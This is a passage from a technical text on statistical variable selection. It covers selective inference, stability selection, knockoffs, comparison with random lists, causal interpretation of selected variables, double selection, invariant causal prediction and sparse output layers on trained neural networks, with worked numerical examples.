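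The simplest remedy is to split the patients into two halves, select variables on one half, and calculate their p-values on the other. Ordinary formulas are then valid because the second half wasn't used to select the variables. Each step has only half the patients, however, so the confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. If the analyst tries several splits and reports only the best one, the p-values are no longer valid, because that choice is also a search through the data.

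Selective inference uses all the data both to select variables and to test them, then corrects the p-values for the selection. For a simple example, suppose the columns are orthonormal, $\lambda$ is 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A variable enters the lasso if its inner product with the outcome is above 2 or below −2, which noise alone produces 4.6% of the time. If a selected variable has a product of 2.5, its ordinary p-value is 0.012, because noise alone produces a value at least that far from zero 1.2% of the time. But among noise variables that enter the lasso, 27% have products at least that far from zero, so the corrected p-value is 0.27. For a product of 4, the corrected p-value is still only 0.0014.

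Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, extended this to columns that overlap. They showed that the lasso selects particular variables with particular signs exactly when the outcomes satisfy a set of linear inequalities. With the rest of the data held fixed, these inequalities confine each coefficient's estimate to an interval. The corrected p-value is computed by comparing the estimate with a normal distribution cut off at the ends of that interval. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, did the same for forward stepwise selection and released the R package selectiveInference.

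Lee and his co-authors tried their method on a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected body mass index, blood pressure and two variables labelled S3 and S5. All four looked significant with ordinary intervals, but S3 was no longer significant after the correction, or when they used data splitting instead. For the strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost identical to the ordinary ones. The correction can make the interval much wider for a variable that barely entered, because an estimate just past the cut-off is compatible with many true values.

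The calculation assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance. An analyst with more cases than candidates can estimate the variance from the full model, but the hospital has too few cases to do that. The calculation also treats $\lambda$ as fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the same outcomes.

Even a perfectly corrected p-value applies only to the variable's coefficient in the selected model, and that coefficient depends on which other variables the model contains. One of the hospital's near copies of tumour volume has a coefficient of 1.89 when it is the only variable in the model and zero when the model also includes volume. If the lasso selects only the copy, a small p-value is correct, even though the copy isn't in the true model.

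### Stability selection

Another approach is to repeat the selection many times on random parts of the data and keep what keeps coming back. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the following procedure, which works with almost any selection method:

1. Draw half of the cases at random.
2. Run the selection method on them and keep the first $q$ variables that enter.
3. Repeat this, usually 100 times.
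4. Keep every variable that entered in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs.

Under two assumptions, the expected number of false variables on the final list, $E(V)$, has a limit:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

For $p = 1{,}000$ candidates, $q = 30$ and $\pi = 0.9$, this is $900 / (0.8 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 1.1.

To derive the formula, suppose each run selects 30 of 1,000 variables, so that a given noise variable has at most a 3% chance of entering. Two halves with no patients in common are independent, so its chance of entering in both is at most $0.03^2$, or 0.09%. A variable that enters in 90% of all halves must enter in both halves of at least 80% of pairs, because the 10% of halves that miss it can belong to at most 20% of pairs. A noise variable therefore reaches that level with a probability of at most 0.0009 / 0.8, or about 0.11%. Since there are at most 1,000 noise variables,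 the expected number that reach it is at most about 1.1.

Lowering $q$ tightens the limit quickly. With $q = 28$ it is just under 1, and with $q = 6$ it is 0.045, so the chance of even one false variable is below 5%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that any threshold $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 tends to give similar lists, but at 0.6 the limit in the example rises to 4.5. The limit applies to the number of false variables, not their share of the list, so 1.1 false variables would be a minor flaw in a list of 20 and a serious one in a list of three.

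One of the two assumptions, that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, is mild. The other is that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that the method treats them all alike, as it would if they were independent of everything or equally correlated with one another. The hospital's data badly violate this second assumption, because the method selects the 200 copies of volume far more often than the other 799 noise variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that nothing guarantees exchangeability in real data, though the limit held up well in their numerical examples. Shah and Samworth dropped both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), using pairs of halves that share no cases. Their limits apply to the number of selected variables that the underlying method would rarely pick, whether or not those variables are noise.

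For the hospital, stability selection would probably return an empty list. Each run needs only a few of the 201 measurements of tumour size, and different runs pick different ones, so none is likely to reach 90%. The empty list is correct in that the data can't single out one measurement, but it doesn't show that size matters. To avoid this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a group enters.

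One test of stability selection used the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium to predict its production of vitamin B2. The researchers shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so selecting any shuffled gene was certainly an error. A lasso with a cross-validated $\lambda$ selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. The test was favourable because the six genes were drawn from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production.

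A variant called the randomised lasso also changes the penalties at random in each run, and it put all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one. It can also exclude false variables that more data can't remove, such as $x_3$ in Zhao and Yu's example. Suppose each variable's penalty is $\lambda$ or $5\lambda$ with equal probability. With unlimited data and a small $\lambda$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter in every run. But $x_3$ stays out whenever its own penalty is high and at least one of the others is low, which happens in 37.5% of runs. It therefore enters in only 62.5% of runs, below the 90% threshold.

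### Knockoffs

The knockoff method pairs each candidate variable with an artificial one that is certain to be irrelevant. If the real variable doesn't clearly outperform the artificial one, there is no reason to keep it. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed model-X knockoffs, a version that controls the false discovery rate. They call a variable null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other candidates are known. In the hospital's data, volume is the only variable that isn't null.

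The rival can't simply be a shuffled column. Shuffling a texture measurement among the patients breaks its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its link with volume. A null measurement that tracks volume would then beat its shuffled rival easily. The method has to preserve those links:

1. Build a copy of each candidate without looking at the outcomes. The copies must be such that swapping any set of candidates with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
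2. Fit a model to the candidates and copies together, for example a lasso with a cross-validated $\lambda$.
3. Give each candidate a score $W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the coefficient of its copy.
4. Choose the lowest threshold $t$ at which the estimated share of false selections is within the target, and keep every candidate with a score of $t$ or more.

For a null variable, nothing distinguishes the original from the copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore shows roughly how many null variables have reached $+t$ by luck. The estimate adds one to that number to be safe:

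$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}}$$

Suppose ten candidates have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, −4, 3, −2 and 1, and the target rate is 0.2.

| Threshold $t$ | Scores of $t$ or more | Scores of $-t$ or less | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
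| 2 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 5, so the method keeps six variables. Without the added 1, the threshold would be 3 and the method would keep seven, but that version controls only a modified form of the false discovery rate.

Because of the added one, a target of 0.2 always gives at least five variables or none. A target of 0.1 gives at least ten or none, so the method would reject all ten candidates in the example. This makes knockoffs a poor tool for finding one or two important variables. The guarantee also holds only on average over many datasets, so a single list can contain a larger share of false variables than the target.

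The method requires no assumptions about how the outcome depends on the candidates, and it works with more candidates than cases. But the analyst has to know the candidates' joint distribution, or the copies won't have the required symmetry. Candès and colleagues argue that this distribution is often easier to know than how the outcome depends on the candidates. Geneticists have data from people outside a given study on how gene variants occur together, and the hospital could use scans from patients whose outcomes it never recorded.

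In practice, analysts usually estimate the distribution, and often match only the means and covariances. Candès and colleagues simulated the effect of errors using 800 cases and 1,500 candidate variables. The false discovery rate stayed below its 10% target even when the estimated covariances were nearly 100% off, and the method found only slightly fewer true variables. These errors all came from fitting the sample too closely, which tends to make the copies too similar to the originals and the method too cautious. They did not prove that other kinds of error are as harmless.

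Strong correlation among the candidates makes true variables hard to detect. A copy must have the same covariance with every other candidate as the original does, so if the other candidates almost determine the original, they almost determine the copy too. In the hospital's data, the 200 texture measurements together predict volume with an error variance of only 0.0003, so any valid copy of volume must have a correlation of at least 0.9994 with volume itself. The lasso can't distinguish the two, so volume, the only true variable, will have a score close to zero.

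Candès and colleagues had the same problem with 377,749 gene variants from 4,913 people, 1,917 of whom had Crohn's disease. They grouped strongly correlated variants, used one variant to represent each group, and reported groups instead of single variants. Their method found twice as many associations as the original analysis of the data. The hospital could also merge its 201 measurements of size into one candidate, but a single true candidate would still fall short of the minimum of five.

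### Comparison with random lists

All of these checks guard against variables that have no real association with the outcome. A list can pass some of them and still be no better than a random list, because in some datasets nearly every list is associated with the outcome. To measure how common this is in breast cancer, Venet and colleagues took 1,890 gene lists from a public database covering all of biomedicine and made a random list of the same length for each. In 295 patients, 77% of the random lists were associated with survival at the 5% level, and 30% had a p-value below 0.00001. Over 90% of the random lists with more than 100 genes were associated with survival, as were 26% of single genes.

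These p-values correctly test whether a list has any association with survival, but most random lists do, because so many genes reflect how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. The association is real, so a held-out sample would confirm it. But the p-value can't support the claim that the genes on this list have a special role in the disease. To support that claim, the list has to be more strongly associated with survival than other lists of the same length. Venet and colleagues compared each of the 47 published breast cancer lists with 1,000 random ones and checked whether it did better than 95% of them. Eleven of the published lists did worse than the median random list.

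The hospital's six texture measurements would do little better than most random lists of six in such a comparison. The selected six account for 49.5% of the variance in the score, but a single measurement that tracks tumour volume is enough to account for 47%, and about 74% of random lists contain at least one. The 49.5% figure alone would therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the selection had found something.

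Every selected list needs a comparison with random lists, because nobody can tell from the list alone how well an arbitrary one would have done. The comparison takes little work, but it has to be fair. A list chosen using patients' outcomes has an advantage over random lists on those same patients, so the analyst can compare them on new patients or repeat the whole selection from random starting points. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* repeated the selection. Its 36 genes came from a pool of 225, so the researchers drew over five million random pools of 225 genes and put each through the same procedure. Only 1,138 of the resulting lists were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those held up in a fourth. Random lists evidently succeed much less often in these data, though requiring significance in three groups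 is also a stricter test.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own gene list, disputes the breast cancer result. It points out that Venet and colleagues tested their three most absurd lists, including the one on laughter, on a single group of patients, and that they counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological theory predicts one direction. It also argues that a random list that does well in one group will fail in others. The point about direction is fair, and lists that merely fit noise do fail elsewhere. The same paper describes lists tuned on one group that separated patients with a more than twentyfold difference in risk but were useless in other groups. But lists that track cell division don't necessarily fail. When Venet and colleagues tested the lists from the public database on a second group of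 patients, 52% were still associated with survival, compared with 67% in the first.

### Knockoffs on the inside of a language model

Variables can also be selected by chance inside neural networks, where there can be tens of thousands of candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to the latents (units) of a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome variable was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the sample had 4,096 sentences.

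The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their joint distribution from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 0.1, the method kept 129 of them. If the guarantee holds, about 13 of those would be false selections on average.

It may not hold, because Enkhbayar built the copies as if the latents were normally distributed. One of the top-scoring latents was zero on 95% of the sentences, so its distribution is far from normal. The argument about positive and negative scores requires each copy to be interchangeable with its original, and a copy whose distribution has a different shape isn't. The copies also came from a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the list would change with another draw. The only accuracy reported, 77.4%, is on the training sentences.

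Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false selections but not omissions, and a relevant latent can miss the threshold if it resembles several others. The paper also describes latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, but null variables get negative scores half the time by design.

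Enkhbayar acknowledges that keeping only the most active latents may exclude rare but important ones, that the method doesn't identify what a selected latent represents, and that a statistical association with the task doesn't imply causal importance. The outcome here was the label on each review, not anything Pythia produced, so even a list with no false selections would show only which latents track sentiment, and the model's output might not depend on any of them.

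## Whether selected variables are causes in the world

A variable can have an association with an outcome that is not due to chance and still have no influence on it. A variable is a cause of an outcome if setting it from outside changes the outcome. Researchers make this definition exact by describing the process with one equation for each variable. A do-intervention, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces the equation for $X$ with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if the distribution of $Y$ then depends on the value chosen. A direct cause still changes $Y$ when the researcher also fixes every other variable in the model except $Y$. An indirect cause acts only through some of those variables, so fixing them blocks its effect.

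A regression coefficient instead compares cases that happen to differ in $X$. Nobody set $X$ in those cases, and whatever made it high or low may also have affected the outcome.

### Three models that defeat perfect selection

In the models below, the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The analyst has unlimited data, so no variable enters or drops out by chance.

In the first model, a hidden variable $U$, also with a variance of 1, drives both $X$ and $Y$:

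$$X = U + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 2U + \varepsilon_Y$$

The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 2 and the variance of $X$ is 2, so least squares gives $X$ a coefficient of 1. Any sensible method selects $X$, because it accounts for 40% of the variance in $Y$. Among cases where $X$ is observed to be 3, the average $Y$ is 3. But if someone sets $X$ to 3, the average $Y$ is 0, because $X$ doesn't appear in the equation for $Y$. The same would be true of the hospital's texture measurements if tumour volume were missing from the candidates: they would be selected as predictors, but changing them would not change the outcome.

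A variable like $U$, which affects both a candidate and the outcome, is called a confounder. *Beyond Correlation* (2025) simulated 500 cases with 20 causes of the outcome and 500 other candidates related to it only through confounders. The second-best method often selected these other candidates. The paper's own method largely avoided them, though on data designed to test this.

The second model is a chain, in which $Z$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$:

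$$M = Z + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = M + \varepsilon_Y$$

$Z$ could be the dose of a drug, $M$ the patient's blood pressure and $Y$ the damage to the arteries. Raising $Z$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit. But when both variables are candidates, $M$ gets a coefficient of 1 and $Z$ gets 0, so a perfect selection drops a real cause. If nobody had measured $M$, the coefficient of $Z$ would be 1, its true effect.

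In the third model, one of the candidates is a consequence of the outcome. $C$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $S$:

$$Y = C + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad S = Y + \varepsilon_S$$

Regressing $Y$ on both candidates gives each a coefficient of 0.5. The true effect of $C$ is 1 and setting $S$ does not change $Y$, so including $S$ halves the coefficient of the only real cause. It also halves the error variance, from 1 to 0.5, so an analyst who judges models by their predictions will keep $S$ and underestimate the effect of $C$.

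More data can't settle whether a selected variable is a cause, because different causal models can produce the same distribution of data. Suppose that $Y$ is normally distributed with variance 1 and $S = Y + \varepsilon_S$, where $\varepsilon_S$ is independent normal noise with variance 1, so $S$ is an effect of $Y$. The model $Y = 0.5S + \varepsilon$, where $S$ has variance 2 and the independent normal noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.5, gives the same joint distribution, but in this model $S$ is a cause of $Y$. Some methods can tell the two directions apart when the noise isn't normal or the effects aren't linear, but their answer depends on those assumptions.

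### What an ideal selection returns

If the candidates include every variable that matters, an ideal method finds the smallest set that predicts the outcome as well as all of them together. That set is the outcome's Markov blanket, which contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, the other candidates add no information about the outcome.

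A selected variable can be especially misleading when it is another cause of something the target affects. Suppose a blood test $S$ rises with the severity of a disease $Y$ and also with the dose of a harmless drug $V$, so that $S = Y + V + \varepsilon_S$. The drug has no causal link to the disease and no correlation with it. But a high reading is less worrying in a patient who takes the drug, so the best prediction of $Y$ is $0.5S - 0.5V$. This accounts for 50% of the variance in $Y$, against 33% for the blood test alone. Someone who reads the negative coefficient of $V$ as an effect will conclude that the drug prevents the disease.

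As *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) explains, the blanket result rests on two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that each variable, once its direct causes are known, is independent of everything except its own effects. Faithfulness is the assumption that no effects cancel out exactly, as they would if a drug raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it by the same amount through another. In a forecast of electricity demand, the effects of that demand lie in the future and can't be candidates, so the blanket shrinks to the direct causes. A hidden common cause can still mislead the selection.

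Many methods called causal feature selection look for the Markov blanket of the variable being predicted, and their developers often judge them by how well the selected variables predict it. In *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), the best of these methods gave better predictions than three ordinary selection methods on every dataset but one. That is good evidence that the blanket is worth selecting when the goal is prediction. But the blanket includes the variable's effects and other causes of those effects, so a variable selected by a "causal" method isn't necessarily a cause.

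### One table of coefficients, several meanings

Even when all the selected variables are causes, their coefficients don't all measure the same kind of effect. Suppose a patient's weight $Z$ raises blood pressure $M$, and both damage the arteries:

$$M = Z + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = M + Z + \varepsilon_Y$$

Both variables get a coefficient of 1. For blood pressure, that is the whole effect, because the model has adjusted for weight, which is a confounder. For weight, it is only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through blood pressure. Raising weight by one unit raises the damage by 2 in total.

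Westreich and Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, because papers often list such coefficients side by side in their second table. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes it to one model adjusting for the same variables throughout. An adjustment that removes a confounder for one variable can block part of another's effect or create a spurious association for a third. Estimating the effect of a second variable therefore usually requires a second model, as *Reflection on modern methods* illustrates with chemotherapy and blood clots. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the other coefficients at all.

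Coefficients are also hard to interpret causally when variables overlap. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers models that include several measures of a person's social position. Each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its measure, so reading the coefficients as separate effects assumes that whatever the measures share has no effect. Yet the shared part may be social position itself. The hospital's texture measurements would raise the same problem, since what they share is tumour size.

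Automatic selection makes these mistakes easier to make. A researcher who picks controls by hand can ask what role each one plays, whereas the lasso selects them for their contribution to prediction. Athey and Imbens say that people often over-interpret the choice of variables in a sparse solution.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

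Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. A model that used their lower death rate to recommend sending them home would have put them in danger. The project rejected the neural networks because they had surely learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other patterns like it they had learned.

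Caruana and his co-authors returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.9%. Their model adds up one curve for each feature and a small surface for each of ten pairs of features, so a doctor can look at every term separately. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the terms.

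The readable structure let people see the asthma term, but it didn't show that the term was a problem. Doctors recognised the problem because they knew that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat it. They might have missed a misleading term that agreed with their expectations. Checking accuracy on held-out patients wouldn't have helped either, because those patients had received the same care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) observes that learning such patterns raises a model's test score.

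The asthma association might count as causal in one sense, since asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. But the model was meant to help decide who received that care, so using it would have changed the care that protected these patients. Caruana notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under existing care.

The repair also depends on outside knowledge. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the data can't show how much asthma should raise it, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Retraining without asthma isn't a safe substitute, since the weights on other features, such as wheezing, may then reflect part of the same association.

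### Double selection

Causal conclusions need causal assumptions, and some methods combine such assumptions with sparse selection. Double selection estimates the effect of a single variable $D$ that the researcher names in advance, and uses selection only to choose the controls. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, set out three steps:

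1. Select the controls that predict $D$, for example with the lasso.
2. Select the controls that predict the outcome.
3. Regress the outcome on $D$ and every control selected in either step, by least squares.

Selecting controls for the outcome alone can go badly wrong. The *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) to the paper explains this with a single control, for which the lasso behaves like a cautious t-test. To put numbers on it, take 100 cases with one control $W$, which has a variance of 1:

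$$D = W + v, \qquad Y = \beta D + 0.3W + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ has a variance of 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ a variance of 1. Because $D$ and $W$ are so similar, the coefficient of $W$ has a standard error of 0.22, and an ordinary t-test drops $W$ about 73% of the time. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too high by 0.24 on average, with a reported standard error of only 0.09. The 95% confidence interval contains the true value about a quarter of the time.

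The first step of double selection prevents this. $W$ predicts $D$ with a coefficient of 1 and a standard error of 0.05, so it is almost certain to be selected. The final regression is then unbiased, and its standard error of 0.2 correctly reflects how little $D$ varies once $W$ is fixed. Both steps can miss a control only if it is weakly related to both $D$ and the outcome. The bias from leaving it out is roughly the product of those two relationships, which is usually too small to matter.

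Belloni and his co-authors tried this on data on abortion and crime in US states. Their method selected between 8 and 14 controls, depending on the type of crime, and they judged the resulting estimates of abortion's effect to be imprecise. The most important control was a state's initial abortion rate. They concluded that the data can't separate the effect of abortion from the effect of some other lasting difference between the states. The estimates also depend on how the analyst codes the controls.

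Double selection assumes that a small number of the measured controls is enough to make $D$ as good as random. It can't correct for an unmeasured confounder, because neither step can select it. The method also assumes that every candidate control is safe to adjust for. In the third model above, if $C$ is a treatment that a doctor assigned by coin toss, no controls are needed. But $S$ predicts both $C$ and $Y$, so double selection includes it and estimates the effect as 0.5 instead of 1. In the second model, if the treatment is $Z$, the method controls for $M$ and estimates the effect as zero.

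Statisticians call such variables bad controls. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, found that even a few among the candidates are enough to bias double machine learning, a broader family of methods with the same logic. Excluding everything measured after the treatment removes consequences and intermediate steps, though some bad controls are harder to spot. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) stresses that the data can't directly test whether a confounder is missing or a control is bad. The researcher has to argue from knowledge of the subject that neither problem is present.

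### Invariant causal prediction

If the researcher has no particular variable in mind and wants to find the causes, differences between groups of data can help. Suppose the equation for the outcome stays the same in several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments, while other things vary. Then the relationship between the outcome and its full set of direct causes is the same everywhere. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a procedure:

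1. Collect data from at least two environments.
2. For every subset of the candidates, regress the outcome on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the error variance are the same in all environments.
3. Keep the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

For example, suppose that in the third model $C$ has a variance of 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and nothing else differs.

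| Subset | Coefficients in the two environments | Error variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 and 5 | Fails |
| $C$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Passes |
| $S$ | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Fails |
| $C$ and $S$ | 0.5, 0.5 in both | 0.5 and 0.5 | Passes |

$C$ is the only variable in both subsets that pass, so the method keeps $C$ and drops its consequence.

The intersection in the last step is necessary because the direct causes are rarely the only subset that passes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, if the environments differ in enough ways, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no consequence of the outcome. For example, a subset made up of the direct causes and an irrelevant variable also passes.

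If each test wrongly rejects a correct subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, the intersection of all the passing subsets can contain only direct causes. The chance that the intersection includes any false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many subsets the method tests.

In return, the method often finds only some of the causes or none. With a single environment, the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. This is correct, since nothing in the data distinguishes causes from other predictors. The hospital could add patients from another hospital with a noisier scanner. The coefficient of a texture measurement would then differ between the two hospitals, while that of tumour volume would not. But if tumour volume has the same average and spread at both hospitals, the scores have the same distribution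 too. The empty subset then passes again, and the method doesn't identify even volume as a cause.

Peters and his co-authors tested the method on the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples and the deletions as two environments, and held back the deletions of the genes whose effects they wanted to predict. They counted a predicted cause-and-effect pair as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into its most extreme 1% in either direction. Of the eight predicted pairs they could check against held-back deletions, six were correct. Guessing would succeed 9.2% of the time. Among the eight pairs with the strongest correlations, only one or two were correct, depending on the data used.

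Eight pairs is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, nine of 21 pairs were correct. Still, few methods that search for causes are tested this way at all. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts usually can't check the output of such methods with the data they have.

The guarantee fails if the outcome's equation changes between environments. For example, if one hospital treats its patients better, the true causes no longer predict the score in the same way at both hospitals. Hidden confounders can have the same effect. In many such cases every subset fails the test and the method selects no variables, but a wrong subset can also pass. Peters and colleagues show that under some further assumptions the method still selects only direct or indirect causes.

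Testing every subset also takes too long when there are many candidates. For the yeast data, the researchers first chose ten likely genes for each target, then considered subsets of up to three of them. A sparse method such as the lasso can provide this shortlist, but the guarantee then also requires the shortlist to contain all the direct causes.

Adding one variable at a time, as stepwise selection does, is a risky shortcut. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) reports a simulation with two true causes in which using only one of them looked less stable across environments than using no variables (0.1663 against 0.1617 on a measure where lower is better). This can happen when changes in the two causes partly cancel. Suppose the causes have equal effects, and a second environment raises one by a unit and lowers the other by a unit. The average outcome stays the same, but adjusting for only one cause exposes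 the shift in the other.

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) lists the amount of computation the search needs and low statistical power at moderate sample sizes as unsolved weaknesses of earlier methods. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) loosens the requirement that selected features be stable across environments, treating stability as one piece of evidence that good predictions can outweigh. This makes sense for prediction when the causal assumptions are doubtful, but it means a variable can be selected without passing any causal test.

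### Experiments

An experiment sets the variable directly. If a coin toss decides the value of $X$ in the first model, $X$ no longer depends on $U$, and its association with $Y$ disappears. Randomisation removes the variable's dependence on every confounder, including unknown ones, so an experiment does not need a list of controls or an assumption of sparsity.

It does assume that the intervention changes the intended variable and affects the outcome only through it. In the yeast data, 38 of the 1,479 deletions didn't clearly reduce the measured activity of the target gene. Peters and colleagues also mention that removing a gene can have unintended effects elsewhere. The result may also not carry over to other conditions. For example, an experiment in which every patient receives intensive care wouldn't show what asthma does to patients at home.

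Many experiments are impossible or morally wrong. Nobody can assign tumour volumes at random, and Caruana and his co-authors note that randomising patients' care just to get cleaner data is usually unethical. When experiments are possible but expensive, a selected list can help researchers decide what to test first, though it will leave out causes like $Z$ whose effects pass through another candidate. Experiments are much easier inside a neural network, where a researcher can change one activation and rerun the same input.

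## Sparse output layers on trained networks, and whether people can read them

The last layer of most classification networks is already a linear model. For each class $c$, it multiplies the activations $a_j$ of the layer before it by weights and adds them up, and the network predicts the class with the highest score:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j W_{cj}\,a_j$$

ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 2,048 of these activations. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. The last layer therefore has about two million weights, too many for anyone to read. But because the layer is linear, sparse regression methods apply to it directly, with the activations as candidate features.

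Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the last layer of several trained networks in this way:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its activations for a given image no longer change.
2. Record the activations for every training image and standardise them.
3. Fit a new output layer with an elastic net penalty at 100 penalty strengths.
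4. Choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best.

The usual software took 13 hours to fit a sparse output layer to 50,000 images, so the team wrote a solver for graphics processors that took 33 minutes. The new solver handled all of ImageNet, which has over a million images, in about six hours.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.03% with the original (dense) layer to 72.24% with the sparse one, while the number of activations per class fell from 2,048 to about 20. Accuracy fell more, from 83.3% to 77.4%, for a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For one that detects insulting comments, it rose from 72.7% to 77.1%.

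A person can examine twenty activations one by one, but the whole layer still has about 20,000 weights. To understand why the network predicted one class over another, they have to look at the activations for both.

### Why not just read the largest weights?

A simpler idea is to keep the original layer and read only its largest weights. Credit companies similarly explain their decisions by giving the principal reasons. Wong and colleagues measured how much such a summary misses by testing each layer's accuracy with only its $k$ largest weights per class, and with only the remaining weights.

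| Task | Layer | All weights | Largest $k$ only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $k = 10$ | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, $k = 10$ | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, $k = 5$ | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, $k = 5$ | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the film reviews, so the dense layer's five largest weights are almost useless there by themselves. The network does as well without them. Someone who read only those five weights would learn almost nothing about how the network classifies reviews.

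This can happen because small weights add up. Suppose ten activations have a weight of 1, the other 2,038 have a weight of 0.05, and all are independent with variance 1. The ten contribute 10 to the variance of the class score, and the others contribute $2{,}038 \times 0.05^2 = 5.1$, about a third of the total. If the activations are correlated, the share of the small weights can be much larger.

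Sparse layers can also have this problem. On three of the 12 comment classification tasks, the sparse layer's five largest weights alone did no better than guessing, although the whole layer scored between 67.6% and 72.0%.

### Predicting the model from five features

Activations aren't labelled, so a person needs a way to find out what each one responds to. Wong and colleagues used two existing tools. Feature visualisation generates an image that maximises an activation. LIME fits a simple model to find the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that raise the activation most.

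They then tested simulatability, meaning how well people who are shown a model can predict its output. Each task concerned one class, whose name the participants didn't know. Participants saw five of the activations the layer used for that class, each shown as a generated image with its weight, and picked which of three photographs matched them best. The correct answer was the photograph for which the model gave the class the highest probability.

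Participants chose correctly in 63.0% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one (margin of error about three percentage points), where guessing would give 33.3%. In some tasks, the correct photograph showed an object from a different class. Participants still chose correctly in 57.3% of those tasks with the sparse layer, compared with 30.6% with the dense one, so they were predicting the model's response and not just naming the object.

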